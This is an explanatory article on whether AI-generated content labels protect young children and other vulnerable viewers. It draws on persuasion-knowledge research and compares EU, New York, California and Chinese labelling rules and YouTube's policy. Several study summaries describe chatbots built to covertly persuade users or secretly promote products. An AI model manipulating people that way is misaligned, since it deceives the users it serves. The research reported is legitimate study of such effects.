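# Do AI content labels protect children and others who cannot recognise persuasion?

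## What an AI label asks of its audience

An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI generated or altered a piece of content. Governments and platforms increasingly require such labels. In the European Union, the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. They require anyone who uses AI professionally to label the realistic fakes ("deep fakes") they publish with it. The hope is that people will judge a video better if they know where it came from. That can work only if they notice the label, understand it and know what to do next. Since the 1970s, research on advertising has found that young children often cannot do this.

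Suppose a six-year-old is watching a video on a tablet in which a child of about the same age tears open a box, gasps, and holds a toy up to the camera. A toy company paid a video channel for the scene, and the channel made all of it, including the child, with an AI video generator. The letters "AI" appear in a corner of the picture.

The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommends to young children and found the site's algorithm promoting AI-generated clips, according to *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (The Star, 2026). Many of the clips were bizarre (in one, a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg), but the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and others worried about the hyperrealistic ones, because some viewers are too young to tell fantasy from reality. Videos of real children unwrapping toys are already an established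 form of advertising. *Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) gives the example of Ryan, a child with 22 million subscribers at the time, who unpacked Hasbro toys on his channel.

### Where content comes from and what it is for

The letters in the corner of the toy video are the AI label. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary of the EU guidelines, people must be able to see or hear the label on a deep fake without special tools.

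The video file may also contain a mark that software can detect but people cannot perceive, such as a watermark hidden in the picture or metadata stored alongside it. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2026) explains that companies providing AI generators must also supply a way to detect the mark, and that a person gets the result when they decide to check. A six-year-old will not decide to check, so while the mark may help platforms, researchers or a suspicious parent, the child has only the letters "AI" in the visible label.

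An advertising disclosure is a notice that someone paid for the content. The one Boerman and van Reijmersdal tested on Dutch children stated that a named YouTuber "is being paid by (brand) to advertise in his vlog".

An AI label shows viewers how content was made, but not whether it is meant to sell them something, which is what an advertising disclosure is for. An AI-made alphabet song that sells nothing would carry the same "AI" label as a toy advert with an AI-generated child. If the toy company hired a real child instead, the label would disappear but the sales pitch would be the same. The Commission describes the purpose of marking AI content as helping people to tell it from other content and to verify its origin, which is a reasonable aim but does not cover selling.

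Knowing that a toy video is AI-generated can make it less persuasive. The child's gasp works as a recommendation because it suggests that a real child loved the toy. An adult who learns that the child does not exist may conclude that nobody loved it, and trust the video less. But the adult has to draw that conclusion unaided, because the label contains nothing about toys, money or recommendations.

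Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared labelling a chatbot as AI with also disclosing its purpose. The experiment had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured their support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

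People had not overlooked the plain label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly afterwards. The more likely explanation is that they already knew they were talking to an AI, as 98–99% of participants in every group did, including the one with no label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn against extending their finding to cases such as a lifelike video in a feed, where viewers may well not know that AI made it. Still, the experiment shows that people can know a message comes from an AI without being more on guard against it.

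### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

Why should knowing the purpose make such a difference? The standard explanation comes from consumer psychology. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them. In their model, a person facing an attempt at persuasion draws on three stores of knowledge:

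- Topic knowledge is about the thing on offer: what the toy does, how soon it breaks.
- Agent knowledge is about whoever is doing the persuading, including their character, competence and aims.
- Persuasion knowledge is about tactics: which ones exist, how they work on attention and feeling, whether they are fair, and how to respond.

A six-year-old watching a toy advert may know a great deal about toys. Their knowledge of who is persuading them (agent knowledge) is mistaken, because the persuader seems to be the happy child on the screen but is really a company that never appears. They would also need persuasion knowledge, which here means knowing that filming someone's delight is a way to make other people want the same thing.

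Friestad and Wright attach particular importance to the moment when a person realises that something is a tactic, and they call what happens then a change of meaning. A viewer who took the gasp for a child's happiness now sees it as a device that somebody chose because it sells toys, although the video itself has not changed. Boerman and van Reijmersdal expected this to happen when children discover that a video they took for pure fun has a commercial purpose, and they expected the discovery to make children more sceptical of the video.

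Van Reijmersdal, Boerman and colleagues (2017) write in *This is Advertising!* that people can activate their persuasion knowledge only once they recognise a persuasion attempt, and that they then use it to decide whether to go along or resist. A parent who recognises a toy advertisement may still sensibly buy the toy because it is a good one. A test of labels that counts only how many people stop wanting the product therefore can't distinguish informed decisions to buy from uninformed ones.

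### Knowing about advertising and using the knowledge

Advertising literacy is persuasion knowledge applied to advertising. Researchers once treated it mainly as what children know, but now usually divide it into three parts. *Can Disclosures Aid Children's Recognition of TV and Website Advertising?*, by Vanwesenbeeck, Opree and Smits, explains these parts clearly.

Conceptual advertising literacy is knowledge about advertising. It includes advertising recognition, which means telling an advertisement apart from the content around it, and understanding what the advertiser wants. Researchers usually measure understanding of selling intent and persuasive intent separately. A child who understands selling intent knows that the company wants somebody to buy the toy. Persuasive intent is subtler, and children understand it later. A child who does knows that the company is trying to change what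 the child likes and wants, so that buying the toy feels like the child's own idea.

Attitudinal advertising literacy means seeing advertising as biased, being sceptical of it and disliking it. It takes little effort, because a child who has learned to dislike adverts does not need to reason about each one.

Advertising literacy performance is the use of both while watching. It covers calling the knowledge to mind, arguing back, or turning the video off.

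Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, proposed the extension because the evidence that knowledge alone protects children was unconvincing. They argue that modern advertising works largely through emotion, so children take it in without much thought and are unlikely to use what they know about advertising. Children's control over their attention and emotions is also immature. A six-year-old who can correctly explain what adverts are for might still watch a toy being unwrapped in one and think only about the toy.

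Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018), in *Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View*, draw much the same distinction between the literacy a person has and the literacy a person uses when faced with a particular advertisement. They complain that studies often use measures of the two interchangeably. Their own scheme divides literacy into cognitive, affective and moral parts. The affective part is the ability to notice an emotion that an advertisement has stirred up and gain some control over it, and the moral part is the ability to judge whether a tactic is fair. This scheme may suit the toy video rather well, since the company is paying for the child's excitement, but the conceptual, attitudinal and performance scheme is a closer fit for how a label works.

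### From noticing to acting

An AI label helps its audience only if several steps succeed, and the food marketing defence model covers the later ones. As *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos* describes it, the model holds that children can defend themselves against food advertising only if they are aware of it, understand that it is meant to persuade, and have both the ability and the motivation to resist. With an AI label, awareness and understanding need to be split further, because the child has to notice and understand the label before doing the same with the advertisement.

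The table shows how many of 1,000 six-year-olds get past each of six steps, using invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. In the first column of figures, 80% of the children who reach each step get past it. The second column is the same except that only 20% make the link from "AI" to a motive.

| Step | What the child has to do | Children left if 80% pass every step | Children left if only 20% see a motive |
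|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Look at the corner of the screen while a toy comes out of a box | 800 | 800 |
| Read | Make out the letters | 640 | 640 |
| Understood | Know that "AI" means the child in the video is not real | 512 | 512 |
| Linked to a motive | Work out that somebody made this to sell the toy | 410 | 102 |
| Used to adjust a judgement | Trust the gasp less, or want the toy less | 328 | 82 |
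| Acted on | Scroll past, ask a parent, or not ask for the toy | 262 | 66 |

If each of six steps loses a fifth of the audience, about 26% remain at the end (0.8 multiplied by itself six times). Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 children would have asked for the toy without a label, and that children who complete all the steps are as common among those 400 as among the rest. In the first column, about 105 of the 400 drop their request. In the second, about 26 do, so about 374 still ask.

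The second column also shows that improving the weakest step helps most. If the channel made the label so large and clear that every child noticed and read it, the final figure would rise from 66 to 102. If it instead left the label small but added something that got 80% of children to see the motive, the figure would rise to 262.

Real audiences don't follow these steps so neatly. Each percentage applies only to the children who completed the previous step, and children who notice small print may also be good at working out what it means, which would reduce the losses at later steps. Some children will skip steps, because a general dislike of adverts can lead them to resist one without reading its label. A parent watching with a child can also do several of the steps for them.

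Boerman and van Reijmersdal measured the early steps in an experiment with children aged 8 to 12. Before a short vlog promoting fish sticks, the children saw a disclosure for ten seconds, in large white letters on a black screen. Afterwards, 79.3% remembered seeing it and 48.3% could say what it was about. Only the children who could say what it was about understood the video's selling and persuasive intent better than children who had seen no disclosure. Even they wanted fish sticks for dinner about as much as the others did (3.39 against 3.54 on a six-point scale). There were only 28 of them, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But these children were older than six, and their notice was very hard to miss and stated the motive outright. A child has much more to work out from the two letters on the toy video.

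Adults tend to have trouble at a later step. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an ebook with the help of a chatbot that was secretly promoting a fifth of the catalogue, and 61.2% picked a promoted title. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a difference too small to rule out chance. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

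This looks at odds with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing the purpose halved the effect. But one notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, while the other was a familiar word beside a product. The stakes were different too, since a promoted ebook may still be good, and someone who knows it is promoted can reasonably take it anyway.

A label that changes people's judgement may not change their behaviour either. *Sensed but Not Told (2026)*, a study of chatbots that adapt to a user's bodily signals, summarises earlier work as showing that disclosure often alters what people think of AI-generated content more readily than what they select or share. People may also be unable to act on the information. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, suggest giving them tools to filter out AI-generated content or opt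 out of it, because without such tools a label leaves users to do all the interpreting themselves. For a six-year-old, that includes reading the label.

### Who may lack persuasion knowledge

Young children are the clearest case of people who cannot recognise persuasion. According to Vanwesenbeeck and colleagues, children first learn to identify advertising by how it looks, then to recognise the intent behind it, and only then to criticise and resist it. Zarouali and colleagues add that preschoolers have trouble understanding that other people's intentions can differ from their own, as an advertiser's generally do.

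This literature pays less attention to other groups, and the reasons for including them are partly inference. The law already asks publishers to consider some of them. In its advice on the EU's draft guidelines, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that anyone labelling a deep fake should allow for children, elderly people and audiences with lower digital and AI literacy who may come across it. Older people do not lack persuasion knowledge simply because of their age, since people keep building it throughout their lives. But an 80-year-old who is very good at judging door-to-door salesmen may not know that a video of a grandchild could be synthetic. People who read poorly may have trouble only with the second step, and a spoken label would then help them a good deal. Some people with cognitive disabilities are more likely to have difficulty later, when they have to connect the label with a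 motive while the video is still running, and a spoken label would not solve that.

Other people can also fail to recognise persuasion when its format is new. In Vanwesenbeeck and colleagues' study, 188 Belgian children aged 5 to 11 judged whether clips and web pages contained advertising. On average, they missed 0.89 of six television commercials and 2.32 of six web banners. Older children did better than younger ones with television but not with the web. Adults have the same trouble. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot promoted books without any label, only 22.3% of people reported noticing that it was steering them. These were frequent ebook readers, who must have seen plenty of promoted books in online shops but had probably had much less practice with shopping chatbots.

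## What the labelling rules require when children are watching

Lawmakers have mostly written AI labelling rules with adults in mind. The main exception is the EU. On 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the AI Act's transparency rules took effect, the European Commission published guidelines that deal with children in several places. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use them as their main reference, so they are the best guide to what a company making AI videos for children has to do.

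### The EU's main duties

The transparency rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Three of its duties are likely to affect children:

- Companies that provide a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide an AI generator must put a machine-readable mark in its output. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
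- Deployers must label deep fakes in a way that people can see or hear. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for purely personal purposes.

Article 50 also covers emotion-recognition systems and AI-written text on matters of public interest, which few six-year-olds read.

A company outside Europe can be a deployer too. If an American channel makes a deep fake and posts it on the open internet, the Commission expects it to foresee that Europeans will watch. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). But deep fakes that date from before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, so AI videos already in children's feeds by then can stay unlabelled.

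### Deep fakes that fool only children

The AI Act defines "deep fake" more broadly than the usual sense of a forged video of a politician or celebrity. It covers any picture, recording or video that AI has made or altered, if it resembles an existing person, animal, object, place or event and would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the AI-generated child who gasps at a toy is a deep fake even though no such child exists. This is true whether or not the channel meant to deceive anyone.

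Under paragraph 115 of the Commission's guidelines, deployers deciding whether content would appear authentic have to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see it. If that includes children, older people or people with little digital literacy, content that would fool only them may count as a deep fake. This departs from the usual test in EU consumer law, which is based on an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Commission keeps a version of that test for chatbots.

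If the AI child in the toy video has waxy skin and a thumb that merges into the box, most parents would see at a glance that the child isn't real. Under an average-consumer test, the channel could then argue that the video deceives nobody. That argument is much weaker under paragraph 115, because five-year-olds may still think the child is real.

The paragraph states only that fooling part of the audience "may suffice", and deployers need not account for strangers reposting a clip to people the deployers never expected to reach. A company that shows a video only to its subscribers doesn't have to assume that the general public will see it, but a channel that posts toy videos on an open platform would find it much harder to claim that it never expected children to watch.

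### What the label has to look like

Article 50 requires notices to be clear and distinguishable. The Commission takes this to mean that children must find them easy to understand whenever children are part of the foreseeable audience. Where children are part of the target audience, footnote 40 of the guidelines adds six tests. The notice must be:

1. child-friendly, right for the child's age, and accessible to children with disabilities
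2. clear, and as simple and short as possible
3. easy to look at again, and available at the moment it becomes relevant
4. in the official language or languages of the country
5. engaging, perhaps with pictures, videos or characters
6. spread out over time, so that children remember it

Taken seriously, this would rule out a small "AI" label in the corner of the screen. A cartoon character who appears and explains that a computer made the boy in the video might pass. The sixth test seems better suited to an app that a child opens every day than to a forty-second clip.

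Many companies will probably look to a simpler document, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026), which sets out a label that companies can adopt voluntarily. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with Article 50, and according to Faegre Drinker, the Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The advertising group Dentsu announced in August that it was the first global marketing company to sign.

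The label consists mainly of the capital letters "AI", in English unless a national language law rules that out. It must be on the video itself, where nothing covers it, such as in the top right corner. People must be able to recognise it without clicking on anything or paying sustained attention. It must appear at the start, after interruptions such as advert breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals.

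Signatories must also take into account that their audience may include children and elderly people. This measure of the Code is mandatory, but it does not require any particular design. The measures that would help a young child most are optional. Bontcheva and colleagues only encourage companies to add the word "generated" next to the letters, or to keep the icon on screen throughout. A spoken notice may be the only kind that a four-year-old can follow, but the Code requires one only for audio. On a video, a spoken notice is optional and cannot replace the icon.

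The icon was tested with users in several EU countries. All the designs were easy to notice, but versions with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and more noticeable. Bontcheva and colleagues report no results for children, many of whom could not have read the word. They also state that the label is meant to inform people about a video's artificial origin, not about whether they can trust it.

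A channel could therefore follow the Code exactly and still fail to meet footnote 40, because two English letters are not very engaging and are not in most European children's own language. In practice, the Code will probably take precedence, because the Commission has written that regulators will concentrate on whether signatories are keeping to it.

### Four videos

Whether the rules require a label that a child can see depends on the video. A young child might watch four AI-generated videos in a row: a toy advert with a realistic AI child, a cartoon of a nursery rhyme, an advert in which mice argue about cheese, and a lifelike clip of a toddler befriending a tiger cub, which a hobbyist made for fun. All four should carry the machine-readable mark, because that duty falls on whoever provides the generator. Only the toy advert needs a visible label.

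The Commission gives an example similar to the toy advert, a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product. It is a deep fake and needs the standard label. A lighter rule applies to deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, where the label can go in the credits or the description so that it doesn't spoil the work. The creative or fictional nature has to be evident to the people watching. The Commission accepts that some adverts are evidently creative, and the channel might claim that its unboxing video is a short story, but a six-year-old who thinks the video shows a real child has not recognised it as fiction.

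The nursery rhyme needs no visible label because a cartoon does not pass for real footage. If the singing cow has an AI voice, the voice doesn't need a label either, because the Commission does not require labels on AI voices for animated characters as long as nobody is deceived about who is speaking.

The guidelines themselves list the mice as an example of something that is not a deep fake. This is the oddest of the four results, because Article 50 treats the cheese advert the same way as the nursery rhyme even though only the advert is trying to sell something. The test is whether the video could pass for real. Other laws determine whether the cheese company has to identify the video as an advert.

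The tiger clip looks as real as the toy video, and a child might well believe it. But the Act's duties for deployers do not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, and the Commission's examples include people who spread their own deep fakes on social media. The exemption ends once the hobbyist regularly earns money from the clips. A feed could therefore show two identical tiger videos, with a label only on the one whose maker regularly earns advertising income. A platform could use the hidden mark to label both. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to help people detect AI content, but the AI Act does not require them to.

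### Could a flying sleigh mislead a four-year-old?

Paragraph 113 of the guidelines excludes unrealistic content from the labelling duty, meaning things that defy the laws of nature or biology "and have no potential to mislead", such as dragons, elephants driving cars, or people flying without mechanical help. The requirement that the content can't mislead adds very little for adults, since hardly any would be misled by a video of an elephant driving a car.

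For four-year-olds it adds a lot. Many of them are certain that Father Christmas exists, so a lifelike AI video of his sleigh taking off from a snowy roof would convince them, even though it breaks the laws of physics. A clip that The New York Times found on YouTube, in which a horse hatches from an egg, is similar. Viewers have to know where foals come from to see that anything is wrong.

The sleigh arguably needs a label on a channel for preschoolers. The guidelines allow content to go unlabelled only if it is impossible and cannot mislead, and paragraph 115 requires deployers to consider children when they judge what looks authentic. The sleigh could mislead preschoolers, so it does not meet the second condition.

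The argument against is that content must meet every part of the deep fake definition. It must first resemble something that exists or plausibly could, and the Commission wants deployers to judge resemblance by an objective comparison, so a child's belief in dragons does not make them plausible. On this view, the child's perspective matters only once the content has passed the realism test. Regulators will probably read the definition this way, because the Commission lists the cheese mice as exempt without any caveat about children, who are an obvious audience for talking mice.

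The narrow reading also has a practical advantage. If everything a four-year-old might believe needed a label, "AI" would appear on most lifelike fantasy that companies generate for preschoolers, and the Commission worries that people tune out notices they see too often. Children who can't read would gain nothing from the extra labels. Still, the narrow reading again relies on an adult's knowledge of the world to judge content for the youngest viewers, whom paragraph 115 seems meant to protect. It also addresses only whether a child thinks mice can talk, and a child who knows they can't may still not realise that these mice are there to sell cheese.

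### Chatbots that have to remind children

The Commission is stricter about AI systems that interact with people. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, and the Commission wants this exception kept to cases where there is almost no doubt. The exception does not cover a chatbot open to the general public if it would be less obvious to children or other vulnerable users that they are dealing with an AI. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal needs a notice, but a character in a single-player video game does not if all players, including vulnerable ones, can tell that it is an AI.

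Where a chatbot may interact with children, the notice must be child-friendly and easy to understand. A line such as "this system uses LLMs" is inadequate for any user. One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for chatbots used by children, elderly people, people with disabilities or people with low literacy. The same goes for AI companions, to which users may become attached. The guidelines don't set an interval for these reminders. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

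California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has specific requirements for minors. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI. In a continuing conversation, it must also, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

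A fixed three-hour interval is easier to check than a duty to remind people when necessary, but a ten-year-old who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every evening might never see a reminder. The Californian duty also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, whereas the EU's applies wherever children are reasonably likely to encounter a chatbot. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further package of laws on 10 September 2026 to protect children from the risks of social media and AI chatbots, the Associated Press reported in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

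### Synthetic performers in New York and California

American states have begun with advertising, largely on behalf of actors. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously that an advert contains a "synthetic performer". The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as a digital creation intended to give the impression of a human performer whom viewers could not recognise as a particular real person. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter. Several advertising associations opposed it, and one warned that it would inject "compliance uncertainty" into advertising.

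For the toy advert, New York's rule is simpler than the EU's because it doesn't require anyone to judge what a five-year-old would believe. The law firm Croke Fairchild notes in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) that the duty to disclose arises from the synthetic performer's presence in the advert, whether or not the advert is misleading.

New York's rule on labelling synthetic performers in adverts does not define "conspicuously" or include any provision for children. It applies only where the advertiser actually knows about the synthetic performer. Adverts for films, television programmes, video games and similar works are exempt, as long as the synthetic performer appears in a way consistent with the work. Games and programmes are a good part of what companies advertise to children.

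California followed on 16 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1050. The law aims to ensure clear disclosure and protect workers in the creative industry, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026). California's statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so this one would start in 2027. It applies when an advert "prominently" features a synthetic performer, according to FKKS's *California legislation end of session check in*. The definition generally covers AI voices as well as figures that appear human, as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) explains. The law might therefore apply to the cheese mice if they speak in realistic human voices, even though they don't look human.

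The June version of the bill went further than New York's in defining a good disclosure. According to the California State Assembly's summary, the notice had to be difficult to miss and easy to understand, and a "reasonable consumer" had to be able to notice, read and comprehend it in context. Most people wouldn't count a six-year-old as a reasonable consumer. California courts judge adverts differently when they target a vulnerable group, so a toy advertiser couldn't safely ignore children's understanding, but nobody knows yet whether courts will apply that approach here.

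The wording, at least, might be better than the EU's. *New York started it, California looks to be next*, a legal commentary from before the signing, lists "no human performer is depicted" as an acceptable disclosure. If a parent read that aloud, a child would have some chance of understanding it, but with "AI" the parent would also have to explain what the letters mean.

California also has a broader law, the AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942. The privacy group EPIC notes that a later bill postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The law requires companies with large AI generators to provide a free tool for checking whether their system made a piece of content, and to offer users the option of adding a disclosure, according to a legislative analysis of SB 1050, the California Legislature's *False advertising*. The user here is the person making the video, so the toy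 channel can decline the visible label, and the child watching has no say.

### China's wider net

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and put more of the work on platforms. Providers of AI generators must add hidden labels to file metadata, and where content could confuse the public they must also add labels that people can perceive. A video needs a prominent notice on the opening frame and around the player. Anyone who uploads AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add a visible notice themselves. If the metadata contains no label but the uploader has declared the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected.

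The duties on uploaders and platforms cover amateurs and apply whether or not the content looks real, so the hobbyist's tiger clip, the nursery rhyme and the mice all need labels. The table compares the rules for visible labels.

| Video | EU | New York | California (SB 1050) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI child in a toy advert | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the child features prominently | Yes |
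| AI cartoon nursery rhyme | No | No, not an advert | No, not an advert | Yes |
| Talking mice advertising cheese | No | Probably not, no human performer | Unclear, because of the voices | Yes |
| Hobbyist's lifelike tiger clip | No, unless the hobbyist regularly earns money from it | No, not an advert | No, not an advert | Yes |

China's approach gives parents the most information, since they don't have to guess whether a missing label means that a video is real or only that it is a cartoon. It isn't clear that it helps children more. The measures set one standard for every audience, and seeing the same notice on a nursery rhyme and a toy advert doesn't help a preschooler tell which one is meant to sell something.

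### YouTube and animation

For most children outside China, the platform's own rules matter at least as much as these laws. YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content in March 2024 and changed its labels in May 2026. The 2024 rule covered content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. It applied to hobbyists as well as companies, so it would have covered the tiger clip, which the AI Act does not. Most labels then appeared in the expanded description below the video, which a young child has no reason to open. Only videos on sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance also had a more prominent label on the picture.

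The 2024 rule exempted clearly unrealistic content, including animation. This makes sense as a way to prevent deception, because nobody mistakes a cartoon for film of real events. But animation is a large part of what preschoolers watch, and the exemption meant that a channel could publish hundreds of AI-generated nursery rhymes without disclosing it. A four-year-old would have lost nothing without the label, but a parent who wanted to avoid such videos would have had to recognise them unaided.

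## The main positions on labelling for vulnerable audiences

YouTube's labelling exemption for cartoons leaves parents to spot AI-made nursery rhymes themselves. How much that matters depends on what labels are for, and campaigners, researchers and companies disagree about this. Some believe viewers have a right to a label whether or not they use it. Others think well-designed labels can protect children who are taught to use them. Children's advocates doubt that labels can protect the youngest viewers and want platforms to change what they recommend. Advertisers object that broad labelling duties cost a lot and achieve little.

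### A right to know

When the EU's labelling code came out in June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that "Europeans have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" comes from AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Assemblymember Linda Rosenthal, a supporter of New York's law on synthetic performers, also said consumers "have a right to know" whether a real person or an avatar is advertising to them, and that cheaper production was not worth "the hefty price of obscuring reality" (TheWrap, *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills Requiring Ad Transparency*).

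The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are entitled to make up their own minds about what they watch and buy.
2. They cannot take account of something they don't know.
3. AI video is now so realistic that many viewers cannot find out by looking.
4. Whoever publishes a video knows how they made it and can say so at little cost.
5. So the publisher owes viewers a label.

In its guidelines, the European Commission calls transparency a "prerequisite" for recognising AI content and links it to informed decisions and personal autonomy.

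The argument that people are entitled to labels doesn't depend on labels changing anyone's behaviour. A shopper who never reads the ingredients on biscuits is still entitled to the list, and a shopper with a nut allergy needs it. If 99 parents in 100 ignore the label on a toy video, the hundredth can still explain it to a child.

People may also want to know whether content is AI-generated for reasons unrelated to being fooled, and a label is enough for that purpose. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), suggested that shoppers may care whether a company hires real actors. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which sponsored the bill, made a similar point about giving consumers a choice.

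But supporters often claim more than a right to be informed. The Commission also expects its rules to reduce deception and manipulation, and an argument about what people are owed cannot show that this will happen. SAG-AFTRA argued that "People deserve to know who is selling to them", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026). On the toy video, the bill's wording, "no human performer is depicted", would make clear that the boy on the screen is not the seller, but it would not identify the toy company.

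Young children are a harder case, because a label is only the first thing people need. A four-year-old who can't read learns nothing from the letters "AI". Supporters could answer that the label is for the parent, but that works only when a parent is looking at the screen. They could also say that a notice the child can't understand hasn't informed the child, so the company must still provide a better one. The Commission takes this position when it asks for child-friendly notices, which turns a question about rights into one about how to design the notice.

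### Labels designed for their audience

Natali Helberger, Marilu Miotto and Hannes Cools, the Dutch communication researchers who advised the EU's AI Office on labels, want designers to decide first what a label is for, and they distinguish three aims. If the aim is only to inform people that AI played a part, a simple notice may be enough, as long as people see it. If the aim is to help people judge the content, "labels alone are unlikely to be sufficient", and people need context such as how the publisher used AI and which editorial standards apply. If the aim is to give people more control, they need tools as well.

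Each aim requires a different label on the toy video. "A computer made this boy" would meet the first aim. To help a child judge the video, the label would also have to say that a toy company made it because it wants people to buy the toy. Control would require a button that skips the advert.

Helberger and colleagues also object to a single "AI-generated" label because it hides how much AI contributed. A photograph retouched with AI gets the same label as one that AI generated. This matters less to a six-year-old than to a newspaper reader, but a parent might treat a human-written story with AI-drawn backgrounds differently from a video with no human writer.

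Researchers studying sponsorship disclosure have taken a similar approach for years. For example, Boerman and van Reijmersdal mentioned the payment in their notice for the vlog, so children had less to work out than they would have from the word "advertisement".

A label cannot convey everything a child needs to know, so some of it has to be taught. At a July 2026 panel, transcribed in Brookings' *Behind the Screen* (2026), David Lowenstein, a former executive at the American children's broadcaster PBS Kids, gave an example from his childhood. He loved *The Dukes of Hazzard*, a television series full of sexist portrayals of women. His mother let him watch it, but she explained what sexism was and had him stamp his foot or snap his fingers whenever he noticed some. He said she had taught him to see something that had been invisible to him.

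He suggests doing something similar with AI. Parents and teachers could play a carefully made programme alongside an AI-generated clip and ask children what they notice, such as whether the story has a beginning, middle and end, or whether the characters solve a problem.

People who hold this view therefore see a failed label as a practical problem that can be solved. Designers can fix notices that children overlook or can't read. Parents and teachers can explain why anyone would pay for a video of a boy opening a box, and platforms can supply the skip button. If all that is possible, it would be premature to give up on labels before improving them and the teaching.

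Helberger and colleagues accept that labels must stay simple, and a six-year-old may take in only one short sentence. The designer then has to choose between saying that the boy isn't real and saying that the film is there to sell a toy. Lowenstein's questions are about quality, so a well-written toy advert would pass them. It has a beginning, a middle and an end, and its characters solve their problem by getting the toy.

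This view is also hard to disprove, because supporters can blame the label's design after any disappointing trial. A fair test would have to specify in advance what counts as a good label and the age below which even a good one would not help.

### Changing what platforms recommend

In May 2026 YouTube announced more visible AI labels, which appear directly below the player on longer videos (Tubefilter, 2026). Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, criticised the change in its *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (28 May 2026). Rachel Franz, who runs its programme on young children, called the change "a step in the right direction" but pointed out that it covered only photorealistic videos. Labels on the animated videos that fill children's feeds would stay in the description. She also said that research shows such disclosures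 to be "ineffective for kids", and called the announcement "lip service designed to dupe families".

Franz told the Brookings panel that much of the cheap, mass-produced AI video known as "slop" is for babies and toddlers, who are the least able to tell good content from bad. No label wording will help children who can't yet talk.

Deception isn't the main harm she has in mind, either. In April, Fairplay had organised a letter to the heads of Google and YouTube from 135 organisations and 102 experts, including the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky. As quoted in Fairplay's *YouTube* (2026), they wrote that slop harms children by "distorting their sense of reality, overwhelming their learning processes, and hijacking their attention". A label might help with the sense of reality. But even a label that fully informed children could leave most of this harm in place,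 because a child who knows that a computer drew the dancing ducks can still find it impossible to look away.

Franz also argued that YouTube chooses what a child sees next and earns more the longer the child watches. She said that some AI channels publish thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio publishes a few, and that even YouTube Kids has no setting to block AI channels. She concluded that this is "not a parenting issue".

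Radesky described parents who put on YouTube because they have no childcare and must work from home. These parents aren't sitting beside the child to read a label, so a system that relies on parents reading labels would least help children who watch alone.

It follows, for Fairplay, that companies should change what reaches children, and that a label by itself mainly helps a company look responsible. The April letter asked YouTube to:

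- label all AI-generated content clearly
- keep AI-generated content off YouTube Kids
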